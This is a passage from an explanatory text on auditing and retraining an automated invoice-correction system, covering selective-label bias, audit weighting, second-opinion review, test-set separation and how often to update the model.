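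With the invoice firm's costs, a system that is wrong 15% of the time isn't worth using even with review, so an operator who relied on the reviewed cases would switch it off. But the released corrections are wrong about 5% of the time, and at that rate sending them to a reviewer gains $4 each, while releasing them without review loses $6 each. The operator should keep the system, leave the original in the 1,000 doubtful cases, and have people check the rest.

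But an audit of 180 is too small to settle the matter. Nine errors are compatible with a true rate of about 2.3% to 9.3% among the released corrections, or 3.6% to 9.9% overall. Above 6.8%, even reviewed corrections lose money. Also, if the auditor wrongly marks one good correction as an error, the weights can add 50 false errors to the estimate.

The same weights apply in training. Three quarters of the estimated errors are in the released group, but that group supplies only 9 of the 159 examples. A model trained on the raw data would learn mainly from errors in doubtful cases, which people would check anyway. Counting each audited example 50 times corrects the balance, but with only nine examples, the model may memorise them. A larger audit would help more than adjusting the weights.

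Without a random audit, the operator has to rely on assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two to get a single estimate from such data. The first is that labeled and unlabeled cases are no different if they look alike in the records. This fails if a clerk picks out an invoice because of an unrecorded phone call. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. A fixed release threshold breaks this assumption, since nobody reviews corrections that score above it. A random audit satisfies both, because chance alone decides which released cases people check.

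De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard adjustments for skewed samples often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. They suggest filling some of the gaps using cases in which experts decide consistently. For example, if experienced clerks always approve a certain supplier's invoices, the developer could label those invoices as correct. This adds data with little effort, but if the clerks are all making the same mistake, it also adds that mistake to every one of those cases.

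### Audits, second opinions and retraining

An operator who plans to train on reviews should record, for each case, why a person reviewed it and how likely the system was to select it for review. Otherwise, nobody can calculate the weights later. The audit should also include some cases in which the software left the original unchanged.

Second opinions are most useful on rejections, which are few and often mistaken. If a second clerk with the same habits independently checked the 78 rejections in the example, the two would agree on about 18 of the 30 real errors but only 2 of the 48 false alarms. About 88% of the rejections they agreed on would be correct, compared with 39% of the original 78. A more experienced person could settle the other 57 or so, which include 12 real errors. Checking all 922 approvals to find 20 mistakes would take far longer. It makes more sense to start with the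 approvals that a different AI model disputes, because disputed cases were wrong more often in the cardiology study.

The operator also needs a test set that is never used for training. Half of the audited cases could go into it, split at random by supplier so that near-copies of a training invoice don't end up in the test set. Thorough reviewers should label these cases, because labels from the usual clerks would give the model credit for repeating their mistakes. Even a good test set becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose among many versions, because one may score well by luck, like the rules in Cho and Sun's pilot. A team that produces a version every five hours will have about 20 after four days.

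The operator has to check the release threshold again after retraining, as after any model update. This limits how often a firm can update a system that releases corrections without a person checking them first. At 50 audits a week, the invoice firm would take almost four weeks to collect the 180 clean cases it needs for one version. It could train new versions more often and run them in a silent trial, but it should replace the live version about once a month at most. It could replace it more often if it used Balachandran's shortcut of judging only the cases on which the two versions differ.
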